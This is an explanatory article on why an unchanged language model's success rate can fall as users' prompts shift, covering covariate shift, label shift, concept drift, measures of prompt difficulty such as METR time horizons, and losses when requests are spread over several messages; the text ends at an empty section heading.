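# How changes in users' prompts affect the performance of an unchanged AI model

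## What does it mean for an unchanged model to get worse?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, an enormous set of numbers that its developer sets during training. A company may keep a model in service unchanged for months while its users' prompts change. A prompt is everything in one request, including any pasted documents. As the prompts change, the success rate, meaning the share of requests the model handles acceptably by some stated standard, can fall even though the model is the same.

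An imaginary company tests a support assistant for its accounting software, freezes the assistant's weights and standing instructions, and launches it in January. The first customers mostly want to know how to reset a password or find an invoice. Word gets round that the assistant is good, and by June customers bring it the problems they used to save for a human agent, such as a bank feed that duplicates transactions after a change of currency or a tax report that doesn't match the ledger. Staff grade a sample of conversations every month by the same standard, and the success rate drops from 82% to 70%. If the company replayed January's prompts in June, the assistant would do as well on them as it did the first time, but somebody will probably conclude from the drop that the model has got worse.

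The arithmetic behind this is short. Sort the prompts into kinds, and then:

**average success = sum over all kinds of prompt of (share of that kind × success on that kind)**

Suppose the assistant succeeds on 90% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones. In January the prompt mix, the share of each kind among all requests, is 80% easy and 20% hard, so the overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. In June the mix is half and half, and the rate falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Failures per thousand requests rise from 180 to 300. Failures on easy prompts drop from 80 to 50 because fewer easy prompts arrive, but failures on hard ones rise from 100 to 250. The entire 12-point drop in the success rate is a composition effect, a change in the average that comes from the mix alone.

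With only two kinds of prompt, the loss equals the growth in the hard share (30 points) times the gap in success between the kinds (40 points), so there is no loss if either is zero. If the model also succeeded on 90% of hard prompts, its average would stay at 90% whatever the mix. Users can therefore change their topics, their wording or even their language without lowering the average, as long as the model handles the new requests as well as the old ones. The average can also rise. If customers drift back towards passwords and invoices until 95% of prompts are easy, the same assistant scores 88% and seems to have improved. On real services, requests have shifted both towards harder prompts and towards easier ones.

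The label "hard" is coarse. The hard prompts in June may be harder than those in January, so success within that group might fall from 50% to 40% even though the model hasn't changed. In principle, finer sorting removes this problem. If every distinct prompt is its own group, with its own chance of success, and the right answers don't change, the average can change only because some prompts become more common and others less. In practice, long prompts seldom repeat word for word, so anyone who uses the formula has to group them, and some changes in difficulty within the groups will go unmeasured.

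### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statisticians had terms for this well before chatbots. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability that each answer is the right one for a given input. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) write the average error of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, as a sum of its errors over all pairs of input and answer, each weighted by the pair's probability, P(X) × P(Y|X). So apart from chance variation in small samples, a fixed classifier's average error can change only if the inputs, the right answers, or both change. The formula for average success is a version of this sum that uses kinds of prompt instead of single inputs and holds the right answers fixed.

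**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). The accounting assistant is an example, because customers ask about duplicated bank transactions more often in June than in January, but the right answer is the same.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a toy example of how this can hurt performance. The input is a single number x, and the chance that it belongs to class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)), which climbs steeply from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around x = 0. The inputs first cluster around −2 and 2, and later around −1 and 1. The relation between inputs and classes doesn't change, so the best possible rule is still to choose class 1 whenever x is above zero. With the paper's numbers, that rule errs on about 0.5% of the early inputs and about 6% of the later ones, because more of the later inputs land close to zero, where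 the right class is nearly a coin toss.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) classes the change in users' prompts after a model's release as a type of covariate shift. It compares those prompts with the ones a developer used to train the model to follow instructions. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines drift between any two points in time, which fits the question better for a model already in use. If users' prompts were far from the training data on the first day, the model would perform poorly from the start, but that difference would not make it get worse over time.

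**Label shift** is the converse. P(Y), the overall frequency of each right answer, changes, while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each right answer, does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic makes one diagnosis more common without changing the symptoms of the disease. The same can happen with a support assistant that diagnoses faults. Suppose there are two possible faults, one in the customer's browser and one on the company's servers, and half the customers with either fault write "the page won't load". In an ordinary week, 90% of faults are in the browser, so the reply "clear your browser's cache" is right for 90% of those messages. In a week of outages, half the faults are on the servers. Customers still describe each fault the same way,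 but the same reply is now right only 50% of the time.

The two shifts can coincide when the input completely determines the answer, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. If every customer pasted in an error code that identified the fault, the week of outages would change only how often each code appeared, so it would also count as covariate shift.

**Concept drift**, in the strict sense, is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the right answer to the same input changes. Suppose the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. The right answer to "Can I return this after three weeks?" changes from yes to no, but a frozen assistant that learned the old rule still says yes. Webb and colleagues use the example of tax law, where a new law changes which taxpayers count as compliant. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model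 trained before 2023, which may well favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Messi plays for.

Strict concept drift overlaps with label shift, since the outages also changed the best reply to an identical message. It often occurs with covariate shift too, though the surveys disagree about this. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought P(X) and P(Y|X) rarely changed at once, and considered such cases impossible to solve at the time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the combination in many real applications. The second view surely fits chatbots better. For example, when a footballer changes clubs, more people ask about the footballer and the correct answer changes.

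How a case should be classified depends partly on what counts as the input. The question about Messi has two right answers over the years only because it omits the date. If X includes the date, "asked in 2022" and "asked in 2024" are different inputs, each with one permanent answer. The change is then covariate shift rather than concept drift, because the old model never learned to answer the new inputs. Lu and colleagues similarly note that drift may be caused by a hidden variable that nobody can measure directly. For a chatbot, the date is easy to measure, but users rarely type it.

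### Loose and strict uses of the name

Some definitions of "concept drift" include users asking harder questions, and others exclude it. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) separate "real" concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, a change in P(X), but a footnote counts the other kinds as concept drift too. Lu and colleagues apply the term to any change in inputs and answers taken together. They know that some authors reserve it for one part of that, but they use the broad meaning because a growing number of publications do. The accounting assistant experienced concept drift between January and June under this broad definition, but not under the strict one.

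The other terms are used almost as inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected half a dozen names for the general idea of data that no longer match. They also found a published definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays the same. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings of "virtual drift". *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) keeps the strict definitions, but its examples can be hard to follow. It illustrates real drift with card-holders who spend differently over the holidays, and virtual drift with fraudsters who change tactics. One could as easily argue for the reverse, since holiday shopping changes which purchases come in, while a new tactic can turn an innocent-looking purchase into a sign of fraud.

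Business writing uses these terms even more loosely. ABI Research's *GPT Problems Are Back in the News with Evidence of Model Drift*, a market analyst's note on reports that ChatGPT was deteriorating, lists several causes of "model drift". One is "Conceptual Changes", meaning that prompts change "in terms of difficulty or context". Strictly, most such changes are covariate shift, because a harder question, or one with a longer document pasted under it, is a different input, but the right answer to each input stays the same. The list also includes fine-tuning (further training) on bad feedback and the forgetting that further training can cause, both of which alter the model itself. "Model drift" therefore covers changes in both models and users. The reports behind the note, including a 2023 study of ChatGPT's changing behaviour, concerned GPT models at different dates.

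In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say that common terminology for monitoring AI in service is still in its early stages. One participant in their workshops used "interpretive drift" to mean the way people change their behaviour as a result of using a system. Prompt shift is a plainer name for a change over time in the prompts a model receives, whether or not the right answers have changed as well.

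The strict distinction is still worth keeping because the two kinds of change call for different responses. After concept drift, something the model learned is out of date, and somebody has to correct it or supply the new fact. After pure covariate shift, every answer that was right in January is still right. Webb and colleagues report an old disagreement about which matters more. One group of researchers considered changes in P(Y|X) more important because a model cannot stay accurate through them without an update. Another author replied that changes in P(X) matter too, because when a type of case becomes more frequent, accuracy on that type has a larger effect on overall accuracy. The fall from 82% to 70% supports the reply.

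### What has to stay fixed

All of this applies only if the model really is unchanged, and identical weights don't guarantee that. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it added an instruction that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic later tested the instructions line by line on a wider set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The product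 had got worse, as users said, but their prompts were not the cause, and the weights were not affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

The infrastructure that runs a model also affects its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Many products also give the model documents retrieved by a search, or wrap the user's words in a template. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists updates to the templates, the search process and the documents among the changes that can alter behaviour while the surrounding application's code stays the same.

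So for a model to count as unchanged over some period, its weights have to stay the same, and so do:

- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and the reasoning effort
- the system instructions and any template around the user's text
- the rules for what the model gets to see of the earlier conversation
- the documents it can retrieve and the tools it can use
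- the software and hardware that run it

An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt because, as Rao and colleagues note, AI outputs are typically non-deterministic. For the model to count as unchanged, the probability of each possible reply to a given prompt must stay the same.

It is hard to say whether an assistant that relies on live web search is unchanged. The search tool may be the same program all year, but the pages it finds change daily, so on a strict reading the assistant is never unchanged for long. The support assistant presents the same problem on a smaller scale. If the company corrects its help pages when the refund period changes, the new pages may keep the assistant's answers right.

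Outsiders often cannot check these conditions. The method in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses a language model to label incoming data, which works only if that model does not shift. The paper leaves consistency over longer periods to future work, since providers may switch model versions or hardware without notice. A customer who reaches a model over the internet can keep their own instructions and settings fixed but must trust the provider about the rest, unlike someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines.

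## How is a prompt's difficulty measured, and how much does success fall on harder ones?

Sorting prompts into easy and hard explained the fall in the accounting assistant's success rate from 82% to 70%, but someone first had to decide which prompts were hard. Put simply, a prompt's difficulty is how likely a model is to fail on it. A company can't measure this from its own assistant's failures, because if "hard" just means that the assistant failed, every drop in the success rate counts as a rise in difficulty, even a drop caused by a software bug. Researchers therefore check how other models do on the same prompt, estimate how long a skilled person would need or how much schooling it takes to understand the prompt, or rate the prompt against written criteria.

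### Failure across many models

If many models attempt the same prompts, the ones that most models fail are presumably the difficult ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, puts numbers on this. Each model gets an ability and each prompt a difficulty, and a common version of the theory links them like this:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap θ − b. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%. An analyst picks the values that best fit a table of passes and failures. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted chances of success unchanged. The numbers also have no natural unit.

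If a = 1 and users' prompts become half a unit harder, a model with a gap of 1 sees it fall to 0.5, and its success rate drops from 73% to 62%. For a much stronger model, the gap falls from 4 to 3.5, and the success rate drops only from 98% to 97%. The first model's drop is larger because the curve is steepest around 50% and flattens towards the top. The curve also flattens towards the bottom, so harder prompts make little difference to a model that already fails nearly everything.

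The stronger model's users may still notice the decline. Its failures rise by more than 60%, from 18 to 29 per thousand requests, while the weaker model's rise by about 40%, from 269 to 378. A support team that counts complaints could find the stronger model's decline more striking.

The drop in success also depends on discrimination, a. With a = 0.2, the fall in the gap from 1 to 0.5 would lower success only from 55% to 52%. Prompts can become harder on a scale that has little to do with whether the model succeeds.

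Estimating a prompt's difficulty, b, directly requires running many models on the prompt and grading all their answers, but a real user's prompt is usually sent once, to one model. The estimates also depend on which models are tested. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, note that such techniques work well for people because human populations are fairly stable, but that the results change whenever researchers add new language models to the pool. A difficulty of 2 in one analysis may therefore not mean the same as a difficulty of 2 in a later one.

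### Human working time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, a measure that doesn't depend on which models are tested. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean to limit the effect of very slow attempts. A model then attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results.

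METR's standard analysis, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out in detail, fits this line for each model:

**log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)**

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Alpha (α) reflects the model's general strength, and beta (β) is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of b. The 50% time horizon, 2^(α/β), is the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is one half. If β were 0.5, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 82% of 15-minute tasks, 62% of one-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks.

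METR put GPT-5's horizon, the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Length here means the time a person would need, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If users brought it more two-hour tasks, the effect on its success rate would depend heavily on which ones.

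Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks, many of their human completion times were guesses, and the best models could complete nearly all the tasks in the test. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

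METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to reporting by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

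An unchanged model's time horizon stays fixed. If users moved from 15-minute programming tasks to two-hour ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate could fall considerably, while GPT-6 Astra's would probably fall only a little.

The human times are imprecise. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until the update had no usable human times, so an expert set the value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than other experts by as much as one person typically differs from another. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The statistics add some uncertainty too. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up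 to 20%. But an error that stretches all the times equally doesn't change their order, so human time is more reliable for ranking prompts than for finding the exact task length at which a model starts to fail.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and need no knowledge of an office's history. METR's times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of a colleague who knows the code, who might finish the new hire's two-hour task much sooner.

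Another weakness is that a prompt can take a long time merely because it contains many separate tasks. METR tries to exclude such prompts, and would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But users may paste in fifty invoices and ask for all the totals. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions, graded as correct only if every sum is right. A model that gets each of these easy sums right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 60% of such exercises (0.95 to the tenth power).

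### Schooling, time and success in real traffic

Much of the best evidence on how success varies in ordinary use, where users rather than METR choose the tasks, comes from Anthropic. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. Both samples date from November 13 to 20, 2025, when most of the traffic went to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each user's prompts and how long a competent professional would take to do the task without AI.

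Claude also judged whether it had succeeded. Nobody ran the code or checked the answers against a key. The researchers compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of chats in which users had left feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They concluded that the measures point in the right direction but aren't exact. The rater was Sonnet 4.5 itself, so it may have missed mistakes when grading that it had also missed when answering. If that happens more on difficult tasks, success falls more steeply than reported.

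On Claude.ai, success was 70% on tasks that needed less than a high-school education and 66% on college-level ones. By this measure of difficulty, if 30 in every 100 requests moved from the first group to the second and each group's success rate stayed the same, overall success would fall by only 1.2 percentage points.

The schooling needed to understand a prompt is a weak guide to its difficulty, however, because it reflects vocabulary and background knowledge more than the work involved. Anyone can understand a request to seat forty quarrelling relatives at five tables, but it is hard to carry out. Defining "homeostasis" takes some biology but is easy. The figures are also averages over categories of task, which can hide large differences between individual requests. Success varied more between subjects, with Claude judging itself successful in 78% of conversations about managing personal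 life and 61% of those about developing software.

Success declined more clearly with the time a task would take a person, at least on the API. It fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If 30 of every 100 requests moved from the short group to the long one, overall success would fall by about 4.5 percentage points. The researchers' fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell more slowly, and extrapolating the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. METR put the 50% point for the same model at 2 hours.

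Part of the explanation is that people in a chat split up their work. Someone who wants a long report can ask for an outline, correct it and then request one section at a time, so Claude never has to complete the whole job unaided. Each API record in the sample holds only one prompt and one reply. Overall success was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API, even though the average task would take a person 3.1 hours on Claude.ai and 1.7 on the API, so task length isn't the only thing that affects success.

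METR gives every model the same tasks, but according to Anthropic's summary of the results, people bring Claude the tasks they are more confident will work. Suppose people have 100 five-hour tasks, and a model could do 30 of them. If people recognise that 40 of the other 70 are too hard for the model and don't submit them, it succeeds on 30 of the 60 tasks it receives. Its success rate is then 50%, but it would be 30% if people submitted all 100.

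Now suppose those users come to trust the model more and submit all 100 tasks. The success rate falls from 50% to 30%, even though both measures of difficulty, task length and the schooling required, stay the same. The success rate can also rise if users learn from bad experiences which tasks not to submit. Appel and colleagues similarly point out that a better model might show no improvement in these figures, because users may respond by giving it harder versions of the same kinds of task.

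Splitting and selection may not explain the whole gap between 2, 3.5 and 19 hours. METR timed real people on most of its tasks and scored the results with programs, while Anthropic relied on Claude to estimate both the times and the success rates. METR's tasks are also mostly technical, whereas Claude's users ask about all kinds of subjects. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes to the gap, so it would be wrong to treat 19 hours as a better measurement of the same ability.

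### Criteria and ratings

Time and schooling each reduce a prompt to one number. Another approach is to list what makes a request demanding and check each prompt against the list. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer, did this when it set up a separate ranking for hard prompts. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, give seven criteria:

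- specificity: the prompt asks for a specific output
- domain knowledge: it covers one or more specialised fields
- complexity: it has several levels of reasoning, components or variables
- problem-solving: the model has to work actively on a problem
- creativity: the task calls for some inventiveness
- technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically correct
- real-world application: the prompt relates to practical use

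A language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, labelled more than a million prompts, and each prompt's score was the number of criteria it met, out of seven. Li and colleagues counted prompts that scored six or seven as hard, about 20% of the total. "Hello" scores zero and "what is cake" scores one. A request for a home-made hydroponic solution for lettuce, with precise amounts of each nutrient, scores six. A request for a Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud scores seven. The score depends on which model does the labelling, and Arena later changed that model.

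The method is inexpensive to run, needs no graded answers and works on new prompts. But it gives every criterion the same weight, and Li and colleagues didn't choose the criteria by looking at which prompts models fail. One of their hard examples asks for the integral of exp(−x²) over the whole real line, with detailed steps. It scores six, but it is a standard textbook exercise with a widely published solution. A request for ten sentences that end with the word "apple" scores only three, even though a model that writes from left to right has to make each sentence lead to a fixed last word.

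In Arena's rankings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed about as well as an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general but ranked much lower on hard ones. Claude 2.1 and some versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo did relatively better on hard prompts. The rankings can't measure how much success fell, because voters only compare one answer with another. If every model became equally worse on hard prompts, the order would stay the same.

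Zhou and colleagues give each demand its own scale. Their method, ADeLe ("AI Evaluation with Demand Levels"), rates a question from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A puzzle about what a character falsely believes might get 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with quantities. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess, because offering four options makes a question easier even if it demands the same knowledge. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 published tests. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings agreed well with their consensus (average correlation 0.86).

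Separate scales are useful because strength in one area can't always make up for weakness in another. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2. Comparing totals would instead predict success, because the model's abilities add up to 9 and the task's demands to 5.

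On each scale, a model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which is the same idea as METR's horizon. Zhou and colleagues put Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science at 4.3, and the model answered 62% of about 3,800 science questions correctly. They then consider repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times. Questions at the hardest level would make up about 99% of the set instead of 18%, and the model's average score would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3. The decline is the same kind as the accounting assistant's, but this example uses a real model's results.

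The ratings also help to predict results. *ADeLe*, an account by Microsoft, which helped develop the method, reports that the method predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks. The same model could score above 90% on less demanding tests and below 15% on more demanding ones. Zhou and colleagues report that the method's advantage over other predictors was greatest on unfamiliar kinds of task, which is useful when users keep making new kinds of request. However, the evidence comes from test questions with known answers, and many users' requests are vaguer.

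### Does human difficulty predict a model's difficulty?

Most of these measures assume that what is hard for people is also hard for models, but there have long been reasons to doubt this. Zhou and colleagues wrote that the general-purpose models of early 2025 could solve extremely challenging college mathematics but still struggled with some basic arithmetic.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption with the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They modeled each task's difficulty for AI as the sum of a curve based on how long the task takes a person, an amount shared by related tasks and an amount specific to that task. They estimated the curve's shape from the data, whereas METR's standard analysis assumes a straight line. Overall, human time predicted AI difficulty well. But the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was,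 on average, barely harder for the AI systems than one that takes a few minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again.

The same proportional increase in task length can therefore reduce a deployed model's success by different amounts. Success might hardly change if users' programming requests grew from 3 minutes of human work to 30, but it could fall substantially if they grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase. Anyone tracking only average task length would overestimate the effect of the first change or underestimate the effect of the second.

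Models also generally do worse on programming problems that people find harder, but the effect depends on what the prompt asks for. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, gave several models 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site with problems ranging from easy to hard. As the problems became harder for people, the models got worse at explaining the solution and at writing the program. But when asked to write test cases that would expose other people's faulty programs, the models did worst on problems of medium difficulty and better on the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the medium problems have more awkward special cases, while the hardest ones mainly require the right algorithm.

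The models' faulty programs tended to fail the same tests, especially when they were repeated attempts by one model, whereas human contestants failed in many different ways. If users start bringing a model more problems of a kind it gets wrong in this way, retrying won't help much, even if people find those problems easy.

The newest results suggest that the time a task takes people is the best measure of its difficulty when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models of the same generation can finish a week's worth of programming. If a coding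 assistant's users began to ask which project to pursue as well as how to build it, its success rate could drop sharply, even if the new questions took people far less time than the old ones.

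## How much does success fall when wording and context change?

An unchanged model can also fail more often because users present the same task differently. A customer of the accounting assistant might describe a duplicated bank feed over four messages instead of one, or paste in a whole year's ledger when ten lines would do. To measure this, researchers take a task with a known answer, change how it is presented to the model, and compare the scores. The comparison is clearest when both versions contain the same information, because added or missing facts can also change the score.

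### Requests spread over several messages

People often start with a rough request and fill in the details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lowers performance. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of six kinds of task: writing Python functions, querying databases, sending commands to other software, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They cut each instruction into pieces that together carry the same information. One of the mathematics problems asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the cut-up version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the target, his hourly rate and the melting rate.

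Fifteen models attempted the tasks in three forms: the original instruction, the instruction split into pieces across several messages, and all the pieces in one bulleted message. In the split version, another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose the piece that best fitted the conversation so far and lightly rephrased it. Each model attempted each task ten times in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

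Spreading out the instructions lowered scores by an average of 39% of their original value, and every model did worse on every task. GPT-4.1's average over the six tasks fell from 76 to 49 out of 100, and its score on database queries halved, from 93 to 46.

Models kept about 95% of their original score on the bulleted list, so the new wording explains only a small part of the loss. The rest comes from receiving the pieces one at a time, even though the model has all of them by the last message. The scoring even favoured the spread-out version, because a model could answer after every message and only its best answer counted (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, the conference version of the paper).

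The models mostly kept the ability to do the tasks but performed them less reliably. Laban and colleagues compared good runs (the 90th percentile of the ten scores) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by only 16% when the instructions came in pieces, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer too early, guess at details the user hadn't given yet, and rely on their own wrong answers. A model given only the hourly rate and the target might answer that Jay needs three hours. When the user then mentions the melting, the model has to abandon that answer to reach the right one, five hours.

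Repeating the information recovers only part of the lost performance. When the simulated user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored on the original instructions. Restating all the earlier pieces in each new message raised it only to 65. In both cases the model had the complete request, but also the earlier conversation that had gone wrong. Laban and colleagues found that warning the model in advance that details might arrive over several messages improved scores by about 1%. They advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

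Splitting an instruction across just two messages can make a model much less consistent. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs was 19 points when it received everything at once, 49 points with two messages and 71 with eight. All 31 instructions were complex, so the effect may be smaller for simpler requests.

These results needn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that Claude succeeds more often in chats than on single requests from other software. People in chats often split a task into steps and make a complete request for each one. Laban and colleagues instead split up the task's requirements, so each new message could change the whole solution. If a service's users move from splitting up tasks to splitting up requirements, its success rate could fall even if their messages don't get longer or harder to understand.

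### Do newer models lose less?

When Laban's team repeated the experiment on newer models, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of the new models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. However, the 33% is relative to the bulleted list, while the 39% was relative to the original instructions. The older models' loss relative to the bulleted list would have been about 36%, so the real improvement may be about 3 percentage points rather than 6.

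Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with five models and 627 instructions. They scored only the final answer and made sampling as predictable as possible. The loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so the set-up makes a large difference, and comparing Luna's loss with the older results would be misleading. Within the new experiment, Luna's loss is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

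*TurnWise* (2026) compares models' replies in longer conversations with their own replies to single messages, and reports that even GPT-5 Chat, a fairly recent model, did worse in the longer conversations. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested seven ways of retrieving documents for a model. All seven improved its answers, but it still did worse on average when the question came in pieces. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes mistook a user's correction for a new goal and forgot the original constraints, and that Astra handles this better, but gives no figure for the improvement.

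There is some disagreement about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models can do the task but misread what users want. The high scores in good runs fit this view. So does an experiment in *Found in Conversation*, in which Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer requests split across several messages as they would answer complete ones. The models recovered to 92–100% of their single-message performance. But this training helps only the next version of a model, since an unchanged model keeps whatever weakness it had at launch.

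### Replies already in the conversation

Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute to the loss. They took finished conversations, kept the user messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Average scores rose by 2.7 points, a small part of the total loss.

The average change was small, but scores on some kinds of task changed a lot. They rose by 22 points on commands to other software and fell by 13 on programming, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the change turned about half of the failures into passes and about 15% of the passes into failures. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. On a subset of conversations, Li and colleagues repeated the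 word until it filled as much space as the original reply. The gain was practically the same, so the shorter history wasn't the reason for the improvement.

Replies from other models can also affect a model's performance. In 2025, LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, began letting visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two newly drawn models then answer the next message, and both receive the reply that won the previous vote. After a tie, each receives the previous reply from its own side. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April 17 to July 25, compares first votes, about 70% of the total, with later ones.

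Google's Gemini models won less often after the first vote. The decline was much smaller when the previous winning reply had also come from a Gemini model, which suggests that continuing from another model's text caused part of the decline. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also won less often, but ChatGPT-4o's win rate hardly changed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. For the OpenAI models, limiting the comparison to cases where the previous winning reply came from the same family gave mixed results.

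As with Arena's ranking for hard prompts, win rates can't measure how much the quality of any model's answers fell. Visitors who continue after a vote may also ask different things from those who leave. Still, the finding is relevant to any service whose users start pasting in answers from other chatbots, because two models that do equally well on fresh questions could perform quite differently after that change.

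### Longer inputs

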